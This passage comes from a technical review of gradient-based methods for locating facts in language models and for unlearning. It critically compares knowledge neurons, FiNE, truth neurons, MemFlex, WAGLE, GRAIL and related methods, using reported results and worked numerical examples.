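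Dai and colleagues compared the selected neurons with a random control by trying to rewrite facts. They first discarded neurons shared by at least a tenth of the relation's other facts. For each remaining neuron, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output weights and added eight times the new answer's vector. The model's answer changed in 48.5 per cent of cases, and the intended new answer ranked first in 34.4 per cent. The same edit to an equal number of random neurons gave 4.7 and 0.0 per cent. The choice of neurons clearly mattered, although about two-thirds of the edits failed to make the intended answer rank first.

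They also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts. Targeting places of birth raised perplexity, which increases as a model assigns the correct text a lower probability, by 106.6 per cent for that relation and 1.1 per cent for others. Targeting work locations raised it by 141.2 and 10.1 per cent. The effects were fairly specific to the targeted relation, but a relation is a much larger target than a single fact.

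### From filling blanks to generating text

Generative models have no blank to examine, so for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the *knowledge neurons* replication uses the last position of the prompt and expects the answer to follow immediately. If the answer has several tokens, it computes the gradients for each token and averages them. The replication also covers BERT, where its results were similar to the original paper's, except that suppressing the neurons affected unrelated facts slightly more. The replication's author suspects that some of the "unrelated" prompts were rewordings of the same fact.

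Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, applied the method to Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each. In Llama's gated layers, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate for the other. They scaled the other number from zero and left the gate unchanged. To handle answers longer than a word, they turned each question into a multiple-choice question and computed gradients for the letter of the correct option.

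Multiple choice brings its own problem, which is that some of the highest-scoring neurons promote letters such as "A" and "B" whatever the question. Chen and colleagues deal with this by weighting each neuron's score by

$$\log\frac{N}{n_i + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $n_i$ is the number whose initial selection includes neuron $i$. With 552 questions, a neuron selected for five of them gets nearly 47 times the weight of a neuron selected for 500. They also remove the most common neurons outright, and end up with about 13 neurons per question on school subjects.

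The specificity ratio is the average change in the correct answer's probability on the target questions, divided by the average change on questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means no specificity. On school subjects, suppression gave a ratio of 5.6 for the full method, 0.55 for random neurons and 1.0 for knowledge neurons adapted to multiple choice. Removing the weighting lowered the full method's ratio to 1.1. Nearly all of the specificity under suppression therefore came from discarding neurons that serve many questions, and very little came from the gradients alone.

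On a second dataset, with questions in six languages, suppression gave a ratio of 36.0 for the full method and 1.8 for adapted knowledge neurons. I would not attribute this difference to factual knowledge, because neurons that process Japanese would score well on this test whether or not they store anything about the people and companies in the questions.

The starting point can also be a value other than zero. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a variant for generative models that measures each neuron's change from a separate baseline activation. It chose this variant as its standard of comparison after finding that it located knowledge neurons more precisely than the alternatives.

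### Scores that need no gradient

Multiplying a neuron's contribution to the hidden state by the model's output matrix shows whether the neuron raises the score of a token such as "Dublin", without requiring a backward pass.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, do this in context. Let $h$ be the hidden state just before the feed-forward layer adds to it, $m$ the neuron's activation and $v$ its output weights. The score for an answer $w$ is

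$$\log p(w \mid h + mv) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

where both probabilities come from applying the output matrix directly, as if the model ended there. Including $h$ matters because the same addition can have very different effects depending on what the hidden state already favours. Tokens also compete. Raising every token's raw score by 3 changes no probability, so a neuron's push towards "Dublin" counts only in so far as it exceeds its push towards other words.

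Yu and Ananiadou tested the score on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept only the questions where the model ranked the correct answer in its top ten, which left 1,350 prompts for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each prompt, they zeroed the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons and measured the probability of the correct answer again.

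| How the ten neurons were chosen | GPT2-large, probability (%) | Llama-7B, probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Log-probability from the neuron alone | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Increase in probability | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Activation × answer's rank score | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Answer's rank score | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Size of output weights | 7.1 | 21.3 |
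| Activation × size of output weights | 8.1 | 22.6 |
| Activation | 8.6 | 22.9 |

The rank score is one divided by the answer's position when the output matrix turns the neuron's output weights into a ranking of tokens. The new score performs best, but only narrowly beats the next two. The bottom row shows that removing the most active neurons made the correct answer slightly more likely, so the baseline that Dai and colleagues easily beat in their work on knowledge neurons was close to useless for finding neurons tied to a fact.

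The table does not compare the new score with integrated gradients, because none of the seven other methods uses gradients. Unlike gradients, the score leaves out the effects of later layers, so it favours neurons that contribute directly to the answer. In Llama-7B, it selected neurons only from layers 17 to 31. A neuron in an early layer may matter just as much by activating one of these. Yu and Ananiadou look for such "query neurons" separately, by checking how closely a neuron's output weights match the input weights of the later neuron.

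FiNE, the method in *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), scores each neuron more simply, by multiplying its activation by its direct effect on the raw score of the answer token. It selects about twenty of the highest-scoring neurons per fact, excluding the last few layers, and then learns a vector to add to each neuron's output weights so that the model gives a new answer. The paper directly compares FiNE with knowledge neurons, and also applies FiNE's editing step to neurons that the gradient method selected and to random ones. In the table, "alias" means that the prompt refers to the subject by another name.

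| Neurons and editing step | Edit success, GPT-J / LLaMA-2 / LLaMA-3 (%) | Success with alias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.5 / 27.0 / 23.1 | 21.7 / 27.8 / 23.1 |
| Knowledge neurons, original edit | 18.1 / 21.3 / 17.1 | 17.9 / 21.8 / 18.1 |
| Knowledge neurons, FiNE edit | 66.6 / 84.6 / 61.9 | 48.2 / 77.1 / 55.8 |
| Random neurons, FiNE edit | 85.6 / 98.9 / 100.0 | 60.8 / 73.9 / 79.0 |
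| FiNE neurons, FiNE edit | 99.8 / 99.9 / 100.0 | 90.6 / 89.8 / 89.6 |

All three models did slightly worse with the original knowledge-neuron edit than with no edit. Most of that failure came from the editing step, since a better editing method raised success on the same neurons to between 62 and 85 per cent. But editing random neurons succeeded even more often, reaching 100 per cent on LLaMA-3, the same as FiNE's own selection. A successful edit on that model therefore does not show where the fact was stored.

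The comparison may partly reflect how many neurons each selection gave the editing step, since knowledge-neuron searches aim for only a handful, so it need not mean that integrated gradients selects worse than chance. In FiNE's own tests, edits generally carried over better to related prompts when FiNE changed more neurons. The alias column is better evidence that location matters, because FiNE's neurons beat random ones there by 11 to 30 percentage points with the same editing step.

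### Neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested what the procedure finds when there is no fact to look for by running it on grammar. English requires "this horse" but "these horses", a rule that involves no knowledge of horses. They masked the determiner in BERT's input, followed the steps and thresholds of Dai and colleagues, and searched for neurons tied to 283 combinations of determiner and noun, with 1,000 sentences for each.

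The search found a plural neuron and a singular one. The plural neuron appeared in every combination with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron appeared in 93 per cent of combinations with "this" and 75 per cent of combinations with "that". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that were not used in the search, and made most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

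Grammar neurons were also in the same upper layers as fact neurons and looked about equally localised. Since the number of neurons depends on adjustable thresholds, Niu and colleagues added a measure without any. They scale each prompt's list of neuron scores to length 1, stack the $n$ lists into a matrix and take its largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

This measure is 1 if all prompts produce the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. It is a useful check on consistency, but it does not measure whether the information sits in a few neurons, because a pattern spread evenly over thousands of neurons would also give a value of 1 if every prompt produced it.

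The search returns a few neurons for anything that consistently affects an answer across its prompts, including grammar, so finding a few neurons for a fact does not show that the model stores the fact there. The model could still have a Dublin neuron as well as a plural neuron, and Dai and colleagues had said that their method would apply to other kinds of knowledge.

### Probabilities that move and answers that do not

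The critique also concerns the size of the effect. Editing the grammar neurons changed the model's preference between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The poor results in the FiNE comparison fit this range.

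A 29 per cent fall in probability is often too small to change the model's answer. Suppose that "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 and its nearest rival 0.15. A 29 per cent fall takes "Dublin" to about 0.43. Even if the rival gained everything "Dublin" lost, it would reach only 0.32, and the model would still answer "Dublin". The neurons contribute to the answer, but the rest of the model can produce it without them.

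Niu and colleagues also argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. Part of their evidence comes from ROME, an editing method that does not use gradients to choose neurons. After a ROME edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL answered the original prompt with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". A person who had come to believe that Rome was the capital would not still say that Ottawa was. But this is a demanding definition of knowledge, and a researcher who only wants to find the weights behind one completion does not need it. The small effect on answers is a more serious objection because it also applies to that researcher's aim.

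Dai and colleagues presented their experiments as a proof of concept and expected that facts spread over more neurons would need larger interventions. Yu and Ananiadou more than halved the correct answer's probability in both their models by intervening on ten neurons, and report that intervening on 300 can influence predictions significantly. Neither point supports the claim that two to five neurons hold a fact. Both suggest that the claim was too narrow, and that researchers should choose the number of neurons based on the size of the effect instead of fixing it in advance.

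### Truth neurons

*Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses integrated gradients to look for neurons that make a model prefer true answers whatever the subject. Zining Zhu, who co-wrote the earlier critique, also worked on this paper. The study used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to draw false answers from models. Each question had one true and one false option.

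For each neuron, they subtract its score for the false option from its score for the true one. This should cancel out the scores of neurons that merely help the model answer with a letter. (*The Devil is in the Neurons* adapts integrated gradients to social bias for a similar reason, since bias lies in a gap between two groups rather than in a single answer.) They then keep neurons that stand out in at least 40 per cent of examples and test whether the average difference is greater than zero, correcting for the number of neurons tested. They select neurons on half the questions and test them on the other half, because using the same questions for both would exaggerate the result.

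Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy in all six models, while suppressing the same number of random neurons left it almost unchanged. The drop was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, where suppressing only 37 neurons lowered accuracy from 62.15 to 43.31 per cent, and smallest in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, where suppressing 655 lowered it from 50.76 to 49.38 per cent. The selected neurons therefore affect the models' answers, which addresses part of the complaint about knowledge neurons, but this result concerns a general ability rather than a single fact.

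It is less clear what the models lost. With two options, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, and four of the six models ended within one percentage point of that. A model that could no longer match options to letters would score the same as one that could no longer tell true from false. Li and colleagues were aware of this risk and set the selection threshold by hand for each model, having seen that a low threshold damaged the ability to follow instructions and a high one left too few neurons to have much effect. Llama-3.1-8B, however, fell well below 50 per cent, and confusion about the format alone would not make a model prefer the false answer.

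## How do gradient methods choose individual weights or modules?

Gradient methods can also score weights directly, without grouping them into neurons. Some then select single weights. Others combine the scores within a layer or matrix and select or reject the whole module. Most of this work concerns unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular information without retraining it from scratch. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, write the usual objective as

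$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The retain loss $\ell_r$ is normally the ordinary training loss on the retain set, the examples the model should still do well on. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the examples it should unlearn. In the simplest version, $\ell_f$ is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so training performs gradient ascent on the forget set and gradient descent on the retain set. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

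Training every weight this way often destroys much more than the target knowledge. Localisation trains only selected weights, but a large gradient alone is a poor reason to select a weight, because a weight with a large gradient for "The capital of France is" may have an equally large one for the capital of Italy, or for any English sentence. The rule must select weights that matter for the target and not for everything else.

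### What each score predicts

Gradient size ranks weights by the effect on the loss of moving each one by the same amount, and weight times gradient ranks them by the effect of setting each one to zero. The squared gradient ranks them by the effect of a plain gradient ascent step, which changes each weight by $\eta g$, where $g$ is the weight's gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, and so raises the loss by about $\eta g^2$.

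Unlearning methods mostly train the selected weights instead of zeroing them. They often use Adam, an optimiser that changes different weights by roughly equal amounts at each step. Gradient size is therefore a better criterion for choosing these weights than weight times gradient, which estimates the effect of zeroing a weight.

Squared gradients also estimate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. The usual estimate squares the gradient for each example and then averages the squares, so a weight can score high even if its gradients have opposite signs on different examples. Averaging first would let those gradients cancel, and squaring the average would rank the weights in the same order as its absolute value.

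None of these scores accounts for the retain set. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget and retain sets. An ascent step on the forget set moves a weight by $\eta g_f$, so it changes the retain loss by about $\eta g_f g_r$. Forgetting through that weight therefore damages retention if the two gradients have the same sign and helps it if they have opposite signs. A simpler way to compare the gradients is to divide the size of $g_f$ by the size of $g_r$, ignoring their signs.

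The four invented weights below show how much results can differ between rules. The forget set has two prompts, and a negative gradient means raising the weight makes the answer more likely.

| Weight | Value | Forget gradient, prompts 1 and 2 | Retain gradient | Size of average forget gradient | Average squared gradient | Weight × average gradient (size) | Forget-to-retain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
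| 1 | 0.1 | −6, −6 | −6 | 6 | 36 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −8, 8 | −4 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −3, −3 | −5 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −2, −2 | −0.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

Each rule picks a different weight. Gradient size picks weight 1, but lowering it by 0.01 raises the forget loss and the retain loss equally, by 0.06. The Fisher score picks weight 2, which affects both prompts strongly but in opposite directions, so any change that damages one answer strengthens the other. Weight times gradient picks weight 3 because zeroing it is a big change, though this is predicted to damage the retain set more than the forget set. The ratio picks weight 4. Lowering it by 0.01 raises the forget loss by only 0.02, but the retain loss by just 0.001.

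Weight 4 looks like the best choice for erasing one fact and keeping the rest. But the ratio can be very large for a weight that hardly matters to either set, so a sensible rule also needs a minimum forget gradient.

### MemFlex

MemFlex applies such a rule to whole modules. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with KnowUnDo, a benchmark that tests whether unlearning also removes knowledge the model should keep. For example, a model should forget where J.K. Rowling lives but retain the title of her best-known work. The privacy half of the benchmark covers 60 fictitious authors. Its forget set has 510 questions about their email addresses, postal addresses and parents, and its retain set has 549 about their names, genres, births and awards. The copyright half covers 30 books. The model should stop rewriting or extending their stories, but should still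 be able to review the books or name their authors.

MemFlex first replaces the correct answer to a forget-set question with a random one and computes the gradient of the loss on that wrong answer. It does this five times and averages the gradients, then repeats the procedure for the retain set.

Using random answers as labels avoids saturation. The gradient with respect to the raw token scores is the predicted probabilities minus a list that has 1 at the label and 0 everywhere else. If the model is almost certain of the correct answer, using that answer as the label gives a gradient near zero. With a random label, the gradient is about +1 at the correct token and −1 at the random one. Averaging over five different random tokens keeps the +1 and reduces each −1 to −0.2, so the result mostly reflects which weights support the model's current answer.

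For each module, Tian and colleagues then compare the averaged gradients $G_f$ and $G_r$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(G_f, G_r) = \frac{G_f \cdot G_r}{\|G_f\|\,\|G_r\|}$$

A module qualifies for training if the cosine is below a threshold $\mu$ and the average size of the entries in $G_f$ is above a threshold $\sigma$. (The printed formula for that average contains the retain gradient, apparently by mistake.) The cosine threshold should exclude modules where forgetting would damage retention, and the size threshold should exclude modules that hardly affect the target. All other modules stay fixed.

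The cosine test is weak, with thresholds from 0.92 to 0.96 depending on the model and the data. At 0.96, a module passes if its two gradients are just over 16 degrees apart. An ascent step along a forget gradient with a cosine of 0.95 does 95 per cent as much first-order damage to the retain set as a perfectly aligned step of the same length. The selected modules are therefore the least entangled available, but they may still be badly entangled.

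Tian and colleagues first taught LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat the benchmark's answers with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table compares MemFlex with gradient ascent plus descent on all the trainable modules, where the descent used retain-set data. Unlearning success is the share of forget-set predictions that no longer match the original answer, and retention success is the share of retain-set predictions that still do.

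| Model and data | All modules: unlearning / retention (%) | MemFlex: unlearning / retention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, private | 90.38 / 66.02 | 82.95 / 81.80 |
| LLaMA-2, copyright | 99.93 / 63.56 | 100.0 / 80.18 |
| Qwen-1.5, private | 95.84 / 57.08 | 89.36 / 78.17 |
| Qwen-1.5, copyright | 99.87 / 55.56 | 99.34 / 80.25 |

MemFlex retained 16 to 25 percentage points more in every case, but on private data it also unlearned about seven points less. A retain set is essential because gradient ascent alone also removes knowledge the model should keep. On private data with LLaMA-2, it reached 96.56 per cent unlearning but only 2.50 per cent retention.

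These results do not show that MemFlex found the right modules, because Tian and colleagues did not test a random region of the same size. Training fewer modules might preserve more knowledge regardless of which ones are trained. The learning rate also differed, at 0.0003 for MemFlex and 0.00005 for all the other methods, and this sixfold difference could by itself affect the balance between forgetting and retention. The experiment therefore does not isolate how much of MemFlex's advantage comes from using gradients to choose modules.

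Breaking a model is also an easy way to achieve unlearning success. After MemFlex was applied, the model repeated the word "her" when asked how fans could contact one fictitious author. This counts as a success because the response no longer contains the address. Perplexity on the private retain set rose from 0.95 to 72.50, so the answers the model was meant to keep had also become much less probable.

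### WAGLE's correction for retention

Jia and colleagues tested whether pruning scores, which estimate how much each weight matters, can also be used to choose weights for unlearning. They selected weights with Wanda, a pruning method for language models, and trained only those to forget, using TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors. Unlearning became sharply less effective as the number of trainable weights fell. Wanda selects weights that keep the model working in general, and its score contains no information about what the model should forget.

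WAGLE itself starts from a hypothetical adjustment. Multiply weight $i$ by a number $\epsilon_i$, let the model readjust to minimise the retain loss, and measure the change in the forget loss. Doing this for every weight would be hopeless, so Jia and colleagues approximate the result with derivatives at $\epsilon_i = 1$, where nothing has changed yet. The readjustment calls for the inverse of the Hessian. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the final score, which replaces the Hessian with a single number $\gamma$:

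$$S_i \propto \theta_i\,[\nabla \ell_f]_i - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,[\nabla \ell_r]_i\,[\nabla \ell_f]_i$$

The first term is weight times forget gradient. The second is the correction for retention. Factoring out the forget gradient makes the formula easier to read:

$$S_i \propto [\nabla \ell_f]_i\left(\theta_i - \frac{1}{\gamma}[\nabla \ell_r]_i\right)$$

The bracketed term is what the weight would be after one gradient descent step on the retain loss, with learning rate $1/\gamma$. WAGLE's score is therefore the weight-times-gradient score computed with this updated weight.

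The correction doesn't necessarily penalise weights that matter for retention. In the four-weight example, the forget loss for gradient ascent has the opposite sign to the ordinary loss, so its gradient is 6 for weight 1, 3 for weight 3 and 2 for weight 4. With $\gamma = 10$, the correction raises weight 1's score from 0.6 to 4.2 and weight 3's from 6 to 7.5. Weight 4, the only one that is nearly harmless to change, goes from 1 to 1.02. With $\gamma = 2$, weight 1 reaches 18.6 and overtakes weight 3 at 13.5. A rule that selects the highest scores would therefore favour the entangled weights here. If the retain gradients were positive, the correction would lower the scores at first, so the effect depends on whether retention moves a weight towards zero or away from it.

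The derivation also has a gap. Suppose the retain loss is lowest when a certain weight equals 2. If the weight is multiplied by 1.1 and the model readjusts, the weight shrinks to 2/1.1, which brings the product back to 2. The forget loss has not changed, so the exact score is zero. The published score is twice the forget gradient, because its first term remains and its correction term is zero. The correction term is zero because the retain gradient is zero at a minimum. It affects the score only to the extent that the model has not minimised the retain loss, but the formula assumes that it has.

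The score can still be useful in practice. Jia and colleagues report that it improved several unlearning methods on TOFU and on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with two models of about seven billion parameters. But it seems safer to treat the score as a heuristic than as a measurement of where the target information is.

### Masks that protect instead of select

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIL*, use gradients to decide which weights must stay unchanged during training, rather than which to update. Using KnowUnDo, they aim to erase private and copyrighted material together, whereas MemFlex handles one kind at a time. Like MemFlex, they select within the LoRA matrices, but they choose individual weights rather than modules.

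GRAIL computes random-answer gradients for four sets of examples: private material to forget, private material to keep, and the same two for copyright. It averages three random answers for each example, then averages the sizes of the gradients over all examples in a set. Averaging sizes prevents opposite signs from cancelling, much as the Fisher score does. Within each layer, it freezes two groups of weights:

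- weights in the top 10 per cent for either forget set and also in the top 10 per cent for either retain set
- weights in the top 20 per cent for both retain sets

All other weights remain trainable. Each group can contain at most 20 per cent of a layer's weights, so at least 60 per cent are free to change. GRAIL identifies weights to avoid but locates the target only very broadly.

Selecting forget-set weights directly is difficult because the gradients for forgetting and retention pick out many of the same weights. Kim and colleagues compared the top 10 per cent of weights for different sets, measuring overlap as the number of shared weights divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets. Within one kind of material, the overlap between forgetting and retention reached 61 per cent, which means the two equal-sized sets shared about three-quarters of their weights. Across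 the two kinds of material, it reached 34 per cent. Two random selections of the same size would overlap by only about 5 per cent. The questions are all alike in form, and the random-answer gradient may largely pick out weights that help the model give any confident answer of this form.

On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the masks improved retention at a small cost in forgetting:

| Method | Private: unlearning / retention (%) | Copyright: unlearning / retention (%) |
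|---|---|---|
| Ascent plus descent on all LoRA weights | 97.34 / 59.62 | 99.79 / 77.74 |
| GRAIL without its masks | 94.17 / 75.18 | 99.95 / 78.08 |
| MemFlex | 94.40 / 72.79 | 98.15 / 89.00 |
| GRAIL | 90.72 / 85.34 | 98.75 / 93.87 |

The first two rows should describe nearly the same procedure, yet their retention on private data differs by almost 16 points. One possible reason is that GRAIL balances the numbers of forget and retain examples. Adding the masks improved retention on private data by about 10 points, so something other than localisation had a larger effect than the masks did. Without masks, GRAIL did slightly better than MemFlex on private data and clearly worse on copyright. Kim and colleagues did not try freezing an equal number of random weights, so their ablation shows that freezing helps, but not that the gradients chose the right weights to freeze.

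### Signs, ratios and repeated requests

SAGO, the method in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026), compares the signs of the forget and retain objectives' gradients at every weight during training, and makes no permanent selection of weights. It uses both gradients where the signs agree and only the retain gradient where they conflict.

An older method, PCGrad, removes conflict from the gradient as a whole, which can leave conflicts at single weights. Suppose the retain gradient for two weights is (2, 1) and the forget gradient is (−10, 1). PCGrad removes the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient, leaving (−2.4, 4.8). Adding the retain gradient gives (−0.4, 5.8), so the first weight still moves against retention. SAGO drops the conflicting −10 and gives (2, 2). SAGO's guarantee covers only the slope at the current weights, measured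 on the retain examples used. Dropping conflicting entries also limits forgetting, since a weight that both sets use heavily may be the one that has to change.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) select whole layers in *Forgetting Only What Matters*. Their method, FOM-UL, scores each layer by dividing the norm of its forget gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norm of its retain gradient. It trains the highest-scoring layers, and if the model still reproduces too much of the forget set, it adds the next layer and continues training. The final number of layers therefore depends on how hard the material is to remove, which is better than fixing the number in advance.

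One test used the world-facts part of TOFU and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, scored from 0 to 10. Before unlearning, the model scored 5.80 for memorisation and 2.90 for usefulness on the retain set. Gradient ascent with retain-set descent gave 4.24 and 2.07. FOM-UL combined with gradient ascent gave 2.96 and 2.42, which is less memorisation and more usefulness. SURE, an earlier method, gave 2.08 and 1.98. FOM-UL therefore preserved more usefulness than SURE but left more memorised text, although the paper's abstract describes it as reducing memorisation compared with SURE.

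Another reason Ranjan and colleagues concentrate the changes in a few layers is that people often compress a model after training by rounding its weights. If weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, a change from 0.32 to 0.34 disappears because both become 0.3, whereas a change from 0.32 to 0.36 survives as 0.4. Rounding could therefore remove many tiny changes spread over the whole model and bring the erased text back. This is a good argument for making larger changes to fewer weights, but it would apply equally to layers chosen at random.

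Deletion requests may also arrive one after another. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, found that erasing one group of examples partly erases similar groups that are due to be erased later, and that erasing those at full strength does unnecessary damage. Their method learns a mask over the gradients for each request and encourages the masks to select different weights. They report that the model kept over 95 per cent of its general usefulness. The location is partly a design decision here, because if a method can steer two similar requests towards separate weights and still erase both, neither set of weights was the only place to make the change.

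### Gradients for facts the model does not know

Everything so far assumes that the model has learned the target. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, take their gradients from a model that has not. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the original model $\theta_0$ on the forget set alone, which gives $\theta_{\text{fgt}}$. The difference between the two, called the task vector, represents what learning the forget set does to the weights. Subtracting it from the full model, which has learned both sets, should undo that learning. In practice it also removes much of the retain set, so Cai and colleagues scale the subtraction separately for each weight:

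$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{full}} - W \odot (\theta_{\text{fgt}} - \theta_0), \qquad w_i = \frac{|g_f|^\tau}{|g_f|^\tau + |g_r|^\tau}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and the formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\tau = 1$ the rule uses gradient sizes, and with $\tau = 2$ it uses squared gradients as an estimate of Fisher information. Both give a multiplier of one half when the two gradients are equally large, but squaring pushes other multipliers closer to 0 or 1. In the earlier example, squaring changes the multiplier from 0.375 to 0.265 for weight 3 and from 0.952 to 0.998 for weight 4.

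On TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Cai and colleagues measured how much of the retain set's text the model could still reproduce, averaged over tasks that erased 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the data. Plain task arithmetic scored 0.207. Using gradient sizes raised this to 0.376, and using squared gradients raised it to 0.414. A model trained on the retain set alone scored 0.748, so even the best version lost nearly half of that score. On the forget set, where lower is better, the scores rose slightly, from 0.059 to 0.072 and 0.080. Multiplying the whole task vector by one well-chosen constant also gave reasonable results, so part of the benefit comes from subtracting less, but these results were very sensitive to the constant. Random multipliers gave very erratic results.

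Cai and colleagues computed the gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$ on $\theta_0$, which had not been trained on TOFU's fictional authors, and report that using the full model instead made a negligible difference. Since the score works about as well on a model that doesn't contain the facts, it measures which weights training on those texts would change, not where the model stores the facts. The same weights may hold the facts after training, but that requires separate evidence.

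Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024), in *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, measured gradients in each layer because they wanted to add knowledge instead of removing it. They tested GPT-2 models with 110 million and 770 million parameters on two kinds of sentence. Some contain facts that changed, such as the office Joe Biden held in 2020 and in 2021, and others mention things that did not exist when the model was trained, such as Hurricane Grace. They computed the gradient for only the tokens of the missing phrase, took its norm in each attention and feed-forward layer, and divided that by the norm for ordinary Wikipedia passages.

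In every layer, the gradient norms for changed and new facts were 4 to 15 times those for ordinary text. They were highest in the early and middle layers, and higher in attention than in feed-forward layers. This fits poorly with the usual focus on feed-forward neurons, though a large gradient in attention may only mean that attention has to retrieve different information.

The size of the ratio is weak evidence of location. An ordinary passage has many more tokens than a missing phrase, and averaging unrelated gradients makes them partly cancel. If the gradients were fully independent, averaging over 100 tokens instead of 3 would alone make the norm nearly six times smaller. New facts are also hard to predict, which raises the gradient everywhere. The pattern across layers is more informative, because length and difficulty should affect all layers more evenly.

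Fernandez and colleagues then continued training on edited Wikipedia text while freezing every layer whose ratio was below average. The table shows the smaller model's perplexity on the missing phrase (lower is better) after training on the 2020 edits.

| Training | Changed facts | New entities | Familiar entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2020 edits | 80.51 | 62.59 | 55.26 |
| All layers trained | 83.39 | 72.42 | 64.13 |
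| Low-ratio layers frozen | 74.55 | 65.08 | 57.75 |

Selective training improved the model on changed facts compared with before the edits, while training all layers made it worse. On new entities, selective training did less harm than training all layers, but the model was still worse than with no further training. The gain was smaller in the larger model, where freezing lowered perplexity on changed facts from 56.72 to 55.19 and slightly raised it on new entities, from 43.97 to 44.20.

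## What does perturbing whole weight dimensions show?

Experiments on weight dimensions have shown, for a few coordinates in a few models, that damaging one coordinate of the hidden state can leave a model unable to produce language. They provide very little evidence about where any particular fact is stored. In the most detailed experiment, researchers used gradients to choose which dimensions to perturb, so these experiments are less of an alternative to gradient methods than they first appear.

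### From a coordinate to a perplexity

In a perturbation experiment, the researcher picks one coordinate of the hidden state, such as number 2100 of 5,120, and changes the weights that read from it, write to it or both, in one layer or all of them. They can set these weights to zero, multiply them by a constant or replace them with random numbers. These choices affect the result. In the four-neuron layer from the first section, zeroing both columns of dimension 2 turns the hidden state (1, 2, 1) into (1, 2, 4), because neurons B and D become inactive. Zeroing only the output column leaves every activation unchanged and gives (0, 2, 4).

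Perturbing a whole weight dimension gives a separate measurement for each coordinate, which adding noise to all the weights does not, but it is a much coarser change than ablating one neuron.

Most of these experiments measure damage by perplexity. For a test text of $N$ tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

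A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens. LLaMA-2, the 2023 model used in several of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so treating all tokens as equally likely would give a perplexity of 32,000, and a model with a higher perplexity predicts worse than random guessing.

Losing a single fact barely changes a model's perplexity. Suppose "Paris" occurs once in a text of 100,000 tokens, and a perturbation lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.0001. If nothing else changes, a perplexity of 6 rises to about 6.0005. Perturbing a dimension could therefore remove several facts from the model with almost no change in perplexity.

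### Choosing dimensions in LLaMA-2

A group at Fudan University looked for the weights behind general language ability in two papers, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and a follow-up (Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The group trained LLaMA-2 further on six languages, with 100,000 samples of each, and used that training to choose weights.

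The two papers chose them differently. Zhao and colleagues kept the weights that changed least, measured as a percentage of their original value. About 1 per cent of the weights changed by no more than 3 per cent in all six languages. Their reasoning was that the basic rules of language are the same in any text, so further training should leave the responsible weights alone. There may be a duller explanation. If training moves most weights by similar amounts, the smallest percentage changes belong to the largest weights, and the rule may largely be selecting weights by size. Zhang and colleagues instead added up each weight's weight-times-gradient score over the course of training. (The labels are a trap for anyone reading both papers, because the important weights are the "Bottom" region in the earlier one and the "Top" region in the later one.)

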